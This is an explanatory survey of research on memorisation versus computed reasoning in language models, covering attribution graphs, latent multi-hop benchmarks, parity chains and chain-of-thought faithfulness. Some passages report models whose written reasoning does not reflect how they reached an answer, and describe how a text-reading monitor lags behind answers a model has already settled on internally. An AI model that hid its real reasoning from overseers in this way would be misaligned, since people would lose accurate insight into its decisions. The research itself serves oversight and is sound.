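Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested the idea in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) by calculating curvature exactly instead of using Merullo and colleagues' approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as before on ordinary pictures but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the ordinary pictures from the noise images.

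They also trained small transformers to infer numerical rules from examples in the prompt. With too much training, the models memorised the training rules and got worse at inferring new ones. Removing low-curvature components from an MLP recovered about half of the lost ability, while doing the same to attention only reduced performance. This supports the link between MLPs and memorisation, at least in a very simple setting.

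The separation also depended on the data used to estimate curvature. Another classifier was trained with 10% of its labels wrong. In one of its late layers, memorised and general knowledge separated much better when the researchers estimated curvature from correctly labelled pictures alone. The language-model results might also change with the sample of text. If the weights used for arithmetic have low curvature only because sums are rare, estimating curvature from text full of sums should move those weights up the ranking and protect them from the edit.

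Bernstein and colleagues caution that the pattern may be qualitatively different in larger models. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the edit on a large language model trained to reason in writing.

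## Can tracing a single prediction show that intermediate steps were computed?

Tracing can show that a prediction depended on an intermediate result if changing that result inside the model changes the answer in the expected way. Researchers have shown this for two-step questions and for sums. Their traces also contain memorised associations that contribute to the answer alongside the intermediate steps, so a token can be both recalled and worked out.

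### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the internal features that contributed to a model's prediction of one token on one prompt, and how those features influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs.

The neurons in an MLP are hard to read, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. For layer ℓ, the feature activations a and the imitated MLP output ŷ are

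a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x is the running total that the layer takes as input, E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the gap between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The second formula lets a feature contribute to its own layer and every later one, which makes the graphs simpler.

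With a trained transcoder, the researchers build and test a graph in six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, roughly a hundred per token.
2. Add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Prune the features and links that matter little to the output.
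5. Group features with similar meanings and label the groups.
6. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns makes step 3 simple, because the contributions to a feature then add up:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives a total input of 10, with 5 coming from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, and 2 from features for Dallas.

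Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so the published diagrams are heavily simplified.

Step 6 is essential because the graph describes an imitation of the model. With error nodes, the imitation gives exactly the same output as the model but may compute it differently. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top token 50% of the time. That test used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones, so the match on routine words is probably better.

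### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin".

The graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, features for Dallas promote "Austin" directly.

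The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model wrote something that was not a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the place and the type of answer separately.

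In the most informative experiment, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of the state they had inserted. A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so later layers must have looked up the capital from the state.

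The swap is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on Texas. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. This is a stronger change than removing the feature, and it might by itself make "Austin" less likely. Some swaps also needed unusually strong activations, particularly when the inserted place was not a US state.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a gentler change to another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by setting groups of neurons to zero. The unmodified model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they zeroed a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Disabling the second lookup apparently made the model give the result of the first.

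Without a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. The remaining support for "Austin" might come from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or from information about Texas in other neurons. This test cannot distinguish between these explanations because, judging by its label, the group seems to mix the starting point (Dallas) with the intermediate result (Texas).

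### Recalled and worked out at once

A model can both recall and work out the same token, because contributions from different routes add up before the model chooses it. In the made-up example above, the "Austin" feature receives 5 from Texas and 2 directly from Dallas. If it needs 6 to become active, removing either contribution turns it off. If it needs only 4, removing the Texas contribution turns it off, but removing the direct one does not.

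Removing an intermediate result can therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model used it, because another route can produce the same answer. A swap avoids this problem by making the routes favour different answers. After the California swap, the Dallas features could still promote "Austin" directly, but the model wrote "Sacramento".

Even the two-step route recalls facts, and it counts as deliberate computation only because the second lookup uses the result of the first.

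### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They identified the features involved by plotting their activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku finds the answer by two routes at once:

- The approximate route combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The exact route combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

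The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer.

The exact route relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, so a model can calculate a sum it has never seen from smaller sums it has memorised. This may also help explain why removing low-curvature weights from OLMo 2 harmed its arithmetic. If OLMo 2 works like Haiku, the weights that hold memorised sums could also be the ones that do exact calculation.

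When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph contains no such procedure.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit of the year therefore depended on an addition in this case, although a reader would probably take the year for part of a memorised reference.

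Haiku can also use a sum without writing it. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to get 27.

### Two-step questions without written reasoning

These graphs cover a few selected prompts. To find out how often models combine facts without writing out the steps, researchers ask many two-step questions and require an immediate answer. Shortcuts are difficult to exclude, and Yang and colleagues did so by filtering their questions.

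Another solution is to train models on made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. That success is strong evidence of an intermediate step because no document links the question's starting point to its answer.

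Such failures have several possible causes. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that training can store two facts using unrelated features, so the result of one lookup does not work as the input to the next. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the correct intermediate result but do not use it in later layers.

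The ability also seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said who else was born in the same year as each. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

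Much larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, used questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to find 37 and then the winner for 1937. The questions combine unrelated facts to make shortcuts unlikely, and they were designed so that guessing common answers would succeed less than 5% of the time. They also avoid descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which works almost as a name for Andrew Johnson and would turn two steps into one.

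| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four steps. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro used prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This meaningless filler raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%, perhaps because the model could use the extra positions for computation. Gemini's scores are less certain because users cannot turn off its written reasoning. The author tried to prevent reasoning by writing the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefill, and counted any response with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

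*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, from September 2026, reports another large improvement. Its author wrote 24 prompts and tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times on each. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any response. One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on a certain capital city's airport, and four versions of the question identified the city in increasingly indirect ways:

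| Description of the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor without identifying the city. If Astra had relied on this shortcut, it should have done about equally well on all four versions. The drop in accuracy suggests that it needed the extra steps, though the longer questions may also be harder to interpret. The 20% in the last row is weak evidence because most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a guess among the seven corresponding elements would be right about 14% of the time.

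The post suggests that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. Facts stored in early layers would then be available again after the model has found an intermediate result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that Astra also answered all 1,000 questions in a set of lookup chains with up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 answered 63%.

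These scores are good evidence that recent models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but they do not show how a model found any particular answer. People outside OpenAI cannot trace Astra's answers because they have no access to its activations.

### Can the graph of a reasoning step reveal a mistake?

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used graphs to judge written steps. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step of the model's solutions to three kinds of problem: true-or-false expressions, arithmetic, and school maths problems in words. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a step was wrong from three groups of measurements:

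- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the output
- the strength and influence of individual features, and the layers they were in
- the structure of the graph, such as how densely its features were connected

The second group was the most useful for arithmetic. Leaving it out reduced the classifier's AUROC from 92.5 to 88.3, while leaving out the structure of the graph reduced it only to 90.9. AUROC is the percentage of cases in which the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

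| Training problems | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| School maths | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier beat every other method when it had trained on the same kind of problem. It usually transferred poorly to other kinds, and in two cases it did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes in different tasks produce different patterns in the graph. Training it on all three kinds restored most of the accuracy. One classifier can therefore learn several patterns, but it probably won't recognise a new one.

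Even the better scores would produce many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in true-or-false problems, the classifier also had to flag 79% of the correct ones. Only 0.2% of these steps were wrong, so in 100,000 steps it would find 190 of the 200 mistakes and flag about 79,000 correct steps. For arithmetic, it had to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch the same share of wrong ones.

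The researchers also used a graph to correct a mistake. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The graph showed a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are only two examples, but they show that the features affected the steps and did not merely accompany the errors.

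The classifier distinguishes right from wrong, but this doesn't separate computation from recall. A model can recall a correct step, or use an intermediate result and still make a mistake.

### Describing graphs automatically

Grouping and labelling the features by hand takes one to two hours per graph, so several teams have tried to automate it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and then sort the features into labelled groups. They tested it on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, with graphs from the small model Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features, and in one the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

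This 3% failure rate measures only missed steps. Every question had an intermediate step, so the test could not measure how often GPT-5 mini would find one that did not exist. GPT-5 mini could make that error because it saw the question and the model's three most likely answers while grouping the features. A reader who sees "the state containing Dallas" and "Austin" can easily guess that "Texas" should appear.

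An intervention reduces this concern. Suppressing the groups that GPT-5 mini found lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening them raised it. This happened even on questions Gemma originally got wrong. A model can therefore have a useful intermediate result and still give the wrong answer.

Patel and colleagues also compared their labels with human ones on 15 other graphs. Another language model had to use a group's label to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. When the groups were of similar size, it succeeded 81% of the time with automatic labels and 67% with human ones. But on arithmetic the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known steps, which would make it hard to distinguish a calculation like Haiku's from a memorised sum.

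ADAG groups neurons by what activates them and which output tokens they promote. Arora and colleagues scored its descriptions by having a language model use them to predict the neurons' behaviour, then measuring the correlation with their actual behaviour. This table gives the average scores for eight groups in the Dallas graph that people had chosen:

| Description of | Human expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
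| What activates the neurons | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which outputs they promote | 0.648 | 0.812 |

ADAG's score for each group was the best of 20 attempts, and the comparison involved only one expert. A correlation of 0.774 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, since 0.774² ≈ 0.60. ADAG scored lower than the expert at describing what activates the "say Austin" group (0.437 against 0.665), which matters because both the two-step route and the shortcut lead to this group.

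### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes make the graph's output match the model's, but nobody can interpret them. If part of a calculation goes through an error node, the graph shows that something contributed without showing what it was.

The method also treats attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the abbreviation of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after "N". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers think it mainly affected where the model attended, which their method could not detect. Anthropic researchers have since added attention to their graphs, but much about attention remains unexplained.

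Many prompts also produce graphs that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, which include rhyme planning, are successes, and they acknowledge that the sample is biased. The examples therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of a model's tokens depends on intermediate results.

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph, whether or not the graph correctly describes how the model works. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

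Long outputs add a practical problem, because each graph explains only one token. If a model has written "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is", a graph for "Austin" can start from the written word "Texas". Finding out where "Texas" came from takes another graph. A chain of thought with 10,000 tokens could need 10,000 graphs. Patel and colleagues' method labels a heavily pruned graph for about 5 cents and a denser one for 61 cents, so labelling them all would cost $500 to $6,100. Labelling them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take a person 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues consider their own method too expensive for routine checking. They also avoided models trained to reason at length, because backtracking would make individual steps harder to study.

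### When can we say that a token was computed?

To show that a model computed a token, researchers need evidence from both its answers and its activations. The model should correctly answer many questions of the same kind, including some that it is unlikely to answer by a shortcut. For the prediction being traced, researchers should find the intermediate result in the activations and label it before they test its effect. Replacing it with another result should produce the answer that follows from the replacement, and an unrelated change of equal strength should not.

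Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Austin" meets the most important of these conditions, because inserting California in place of Texas changed the answer to "Sacramento". But training may well have linked Dallas and Austin directly, and the graph contains such a link. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model used Texas, but not that it needed Texas to find the answer. The year 1995 in the journal citation also passes the replacement test. The only evidence for GPT-6 Astra is its answers, which make silent computation likely but don't show which steps the model took.

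It is harder to show that a token was not computed. A graph for "by" after "think step" might contain only features for the preceding words, but an intermediate result could still be in an error node, in the attention patterns or among the features that pruning removed. In one of Patel and colleagues' 100 graphs, the intermediate step was missing altogether, but that does not prove that Gemma answered from memory.

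## Can a series of simple completions amount to reasoning?

A series of simple completions can carry out a computation if each one writes down a result that the next one uses. A model can then solve problems it has never seen, even though a short table of word counts could predict every step. Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition, but it is a factual question whether a particular model applies its steps to unfamiliar inputs. Most of the detailed evidence on that question comes from small models.

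### Is a model only a map from context to probabilities?

Højer argues that it is a mistake to say that language models reason. Common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer contrasts this with a formal description of a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that gives a probability distribution for every possible input. The input is the text so far, up to a maximum of L tokens, and the output is the next-token distribution:

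κ(next token | last L tokens)

An n-gram model is also a kernel of this kind, with L = n − 1. Training adjusts κ to give high probabilities to continuations that occur in the training text, but doesn't require κ to respect logic. Højer concludes that logical-looking outputs reflect regularities in the data, and proposes calling such outputs "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction.

The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. A kernel specifies only which output goes with which input, and different mechanisms can produce the same output, as with "Austin" in the Dallas example. A language model also cannot store a next-token distribution for every context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of just ten tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them appear in the training text. The network must therefore handle new contexts in some other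 way, which could be by relying on a crude resemblance to old ones or by applying a general procedure.

Højer's point about training is stronger, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Training that rewards only likely continuations doesn't guarantee logical consistency, and Højer cites several studies in which models were inconsistent. But a model might still learn a valid procedure from its data. Højer also accepts that a chain of thought makes a model strictly more expressive, meaning that it can compute things it otherwise couldn't. The kernel stays the same throughout the chain, so the extra power must come from applying the kernel repeatedly to its own output.

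### Twenty bits and four transitions

Parity is a simple example. A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of 1s, and odd parity otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so a model that answered from memory would need to store over a million answers. Copying the answer from the most similar known string would not help, because strings that differ by one bit have opposite parity.

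A model that writes down the running parity after each bit needs only four transitions:

| Parity so far | Next bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| odd | 1 | even |

For the string 1011, starting from even, the model writes "1 odd 0 odd 1 even 1 odd", and the last word is the answer.

Each parity word depends only on the previous parity word and the new bit, so a table of three-token sequences would predict it perfectly. "Odd" after "even 1" is as predictable as "step" after "step by". Yet the last word is right for all 1,048,576 strings and depends on every bit. Changing one parity word halfway through changes every later one, including the answer. The chain is therefore deliberate computation in the sense used here, even though text statistics can predict each parity word.

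In practice, the model must also copy each bit from the prompt without losing its place, and small error rates add up. If each transition independently goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer for 20 bits is wrong about one time in six.

Theoretical work suggests that the written steps also make parity easier to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound on the error of a transformer that learns parity with a chain of thought and a much less favourable one without it, though a poor bound doesn't prove that learning must fail. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer can learn parity efficiently, but the training penalises errors in every intermediate result, which gives the model much more guidance than the final answer alone would.

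### Learning transitions instead of whole solutions

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) extends the idea beyond parity. If the last c tokens determine which tokens can validly come next, one can draw a graph with a point for every sequence of c tokens and an arrow for every valid transition to the next sequence. This graph is part of a de Bruijn graph, and each written solution is a path through it.

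A path counts as covered if every arrow in it appears somewhere in the training examples, even if no example contains the whole path. If the graph has no loops and the examples are randomly chosen paths, the average number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most

number of arrows / ε

The bound is this low because an arrow that rarely turns up in the examples is also one that few paths need.

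Nadgir and colleagues also prove that paths can far outnumber arrows. For a vocabulary of 20 tokens and c = 2, their formulas allow a graph with at most 4,200 arrows but at least 601 million paths. About 84,000 examples would be enough, on average, to cover 95% of the paths. The examples can be short, because paths of up to 5 steps include every arrow, even though the longest path has at least 34 steps. These theorems do not strictly apply to the parity chain, because it keeps returning to the same contexts, but it needs fewer examples for the same reason.

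A model might still fail to learn from training data that has this coverage, so Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers with about 800,000 parameters on paths through such graphs. The number of examples the models needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows. In some cases, the models saw only one path in 100 billion and still gave a substantial probability to more than 95% of all paths. They also learned paths longer than any in their training data.

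The next experiment used ordinary mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to write each operation and the equation it produced, for example "subtract 10 from both sides" followed by −4(2x + 13) = −132. It solved 97.3% of new problems. A version that wrote only the operations solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% for a version that gave the answer immediately. Although a list of operations resembles worked steps, the model still has to keep track of the equation without writing it down. A model that writes the equations can choose "subtract 13" from 2x + 13 = 33 without using anything earlier.

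When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, models that often wrote equations tended to solve it and ignore their earlier work, which confirmed that the written equations affected what followed. This dependence also made the models more vulnerable to errors. When the model's operation had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one at each step, the version that wrote every equation gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 for the version that wrote none.

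Longer text alone does not explain the benefit. In a second task, models answered questions about where characters in a story thought objects were. Models that wrote down the current situation after each event were right 86.6% of the time. Those that retold each event and described only what it changed wrote nearly as much, but were right 43.8% of the time.

In the equation task, accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 12 operations, the maximum in the training data, and then fell significantly. This may be because longer problems start with longer equations and so contain transitions the model had never seen. The theorem guarantees success on longer problems only if the short ones include every transition, which is easier to arrange in an artificial graph than in algebra.

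To test whether larger models also work from recent text, Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B see only the prompt and its most recent tokens. On school maths problems, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy when it could see its last 70 tokens, although its correct solutions were usually about 1,000 tokens long. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none. It needed the last 900 tokens for graduate-level science questions. The model may still have used earlier text, since the activations at a recent token can contain information from tokens that are no longer visible.

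### General rules and familiar phrases

Almost every sequence of 70 tokens is new, so a model that works from a window of that length must apply what it has learned to contexts it has not seen. A model that writes "subtract 13 from both sides" is applying a general rule, rather than copying a phrase whose words often occur together, if it can do the same with 17 or with an equation of an unusual form.

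In the parity chain, a model can give correct answers by completing a familiar phrase instead of applying the rule. Suppose it has mostly seen "odd" after "1" and writes "odd" every time. It will be right whenever the parity before the "1" was even, so a few correct examples will not reveal the problem. A test has to put "odd" before the "1", so that the rule requires "even" but the familiar completion is still "odd". In the STIM experiments, accuracy fell sharply on rare inputs, but this is weaker evidence of copying because those inputs were also harder.

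A model can also combine steps correctly without finding the simplest rule behind them. In a control experiment, Nadgir and colleagues relabelled the tokens in their artificial paths with a fixed code that changed from one block of positions to the next. This kept the underlying graph the same but greatly increased the number of visible transitions. The transformers needed as many examples as expected for that larger number, so they apparently learned the visible transitions separately instead of discovering the code.

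A 2025 study at Arizona State University concluded, more pessimistically, that chains of thought copy patterns from training. According to the blogger Goedecke's summary, performance dropped noticeably when a problem needed slightly more steps than the training examples, or when the researchers added a meaningless token. Goedecke objects that the study used a toy model, but this objection applies equally to the encouraging results from Nadgir and colleagues' tiny transformers. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved a leap-year question that the study had used to illustrate contradictory reasoning, though one correct answer is little evidence of how those models found it.

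### Following the rules of an invented language

The invented-language tests by Zimmerman and colleagues address copying more directly, because the correct answers don't look like ordinary text. The simplest tests used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". Models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of the pairs, or a story in a language built from the pairs. If models just repeated unusual material from the prompt, the last two conditions should have given similar results. The table shows the median share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed text outside the story.

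| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed only | Pairs used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The Llama base model failed this test because its results in the last two conditions did not reliably differ. In another group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each clause. When the instructions also required the verb to be unrelated in meaning, every model added verbs that were less similar to the original ones.

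Translation was much harder. One task combined about 17 rules and used digits for words and grammatical markers. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes

354075608095!-

Here 0 separates the words. "Her" is 354, with 3 for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession. "Mother's" is 756, "cat" is 8 and "was" is 95, where the 5 now marks the past tense. The exclamation mark stands for a positive emotion. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so a model could not copy any characters of the answer from it.

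Qwen with written reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, on a scale where 1 is an exact match in letter patterns. GPT-4o came second with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen did far better with written reasoning than without it. This fits the idea that a chain of simple substitutions can solve a task that is too complex for one step, though Zimmerman and colleagues have not yet analysed what Qwen wrote.

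To check for recall, the researchers searched eight training corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of the rule about 0, at most four times per corpus, in unrelated texts about embroidery files and web links. They also used infini-gram to test whether word counts could continue the translations. In 11 of 12 versions, no corpus gave any part of the correct continuation as its top prediction. In the twelfth, the prediction did not match the start of the continuation.

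These checks make recall of whole answers very unlikely, but they give less assurance for the more capable models. Training data is public for OLMo, which failed the digit translation, but not for GPT-4o or Qwen. ChatGPT also appeared to have retained part of a rule weeks after the researchers tried the rule out, though they consider it very unlikely that their tests leaked into training this way.

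### A dispute about words or about models?

Part of the disagreement is about words. Højer describes models as maps from a limited context to the next token, and so do Nadgir and colleagues. Højer calls the result inference, while Nadgir and colleagues call it step-by-step reasoning when each step depends mainly on recent text. The choice of term doesn't affect what a model will write after "even 1". Zimmerman and colleagues avoid the word "reasoning" for their own results and claim only that models can form abstractions from the meaning of instructions.

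Other disagreements are factual. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. In his view, a chain of thought is like mumbling to jog one's memory, and in most cases the model probably hasn't learned the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that a training quirk in now-obsolete models caused some well-known failures.

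These views predict different outcomes when someone changes an intermediate result. If the words only help the model recall an answer, the answer should often stay the same. If the model applies an algorithm to what it has written, the answer should change to match, and accuracy should hold up on longer problems. The small equation-solving model's answers did change to match, but it did worse on longer problems, which suggests that it had learned real steps with a limited range. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment on the leading models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

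Højer proposes two measurements that could make the factual part more precise. One is how much a model's next-token distribution changes when someone rewords a problem but keeps its logic. The other is how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows from a rule. Højer thinks good scores would show only that the kernel is stable. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

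## What does this mean for trusting a model's written reasoning?

People read a model's chain of thought to learn how the model got its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain reflects what produced that answer. The written steps are good evidence of how the model got its answer when it could not have found the answer without writing them down. On easier questions, a model often has its answer almost from the start, and its written steps may omit what determined that answer.

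### Three separate faults

A chain of thought may consist of routine wording, it may contain steps that the answer does not depend on, or it may leave out what really caused the answer. Each fault can occur without the other two:

| Chain of thought | Routine wording | Answer does not depend on the steps | Real cause left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parity chain "1 odd 0 odd 1 even 1 odd" | Yes | No | No |
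| A model writes that it remembers the answer, then adds an unusual proof that makes no difference to it | No | Yes | No |
| A model inclined to answer "yes" gives a film the wrong release date, and "yes" follows from that date | No | No | Yes |

In the last example, changing the date in the reasoning step would change the answer, but we can't tell from the text why the model wrote that date.

Routine text can also affect later predictions in real models. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct add numbers of up to six digits and write out its steps. Dalton then stopped the model from attending to one statement at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the fully trained model, blocking the highly formulaic statements about carrying a 1 had more effect than blocking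 random statements, while blocking statements that only repeated the problem had little effect. This measure counts any change in a later step or in the answer, so a large effect does not mean that the answer became wrong.

### Predicting the answer partway through

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for steps that the answer does not depend on. They used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. The researchers tried to predict each final answer from the first part of the chain, in three ways:

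- **Probe:** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. This one gives every token so far a weight, combines their activations accordingly, and estimates the probability of each option from A to D.
- **Forced answer:** The researchers cut the chain off and make the model answer immediately.
- **Monitor:** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which option the model has settled on, or "N/A" if the text does not show one.

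The monitor has access only to the model's written text, while the other two methods can use its activations. If they predict the answer much earlier than the monitor does, the model probably has an answer it has not yet written. Boppana and colleagues call it performative reasoning when a model keeps producing reasoning text after it has internally settled on an answer, without indicating this in the text. This settling happens over the course of a text, unlike the settling of a single token from layer to layer.

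On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions, which mostly require recall on MMLU and several steps on GPQA-Diamond.

To put a number on this, they divided the chains into sections of 5% of their length, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared the slopes:

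performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy stays at 90% while the monitor's rises steadily from 10% to 90%. Over the whole chain, the slopes are 0 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.8. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the rate is 0. The researchers calculated the rate for forced answers in the same way.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
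|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
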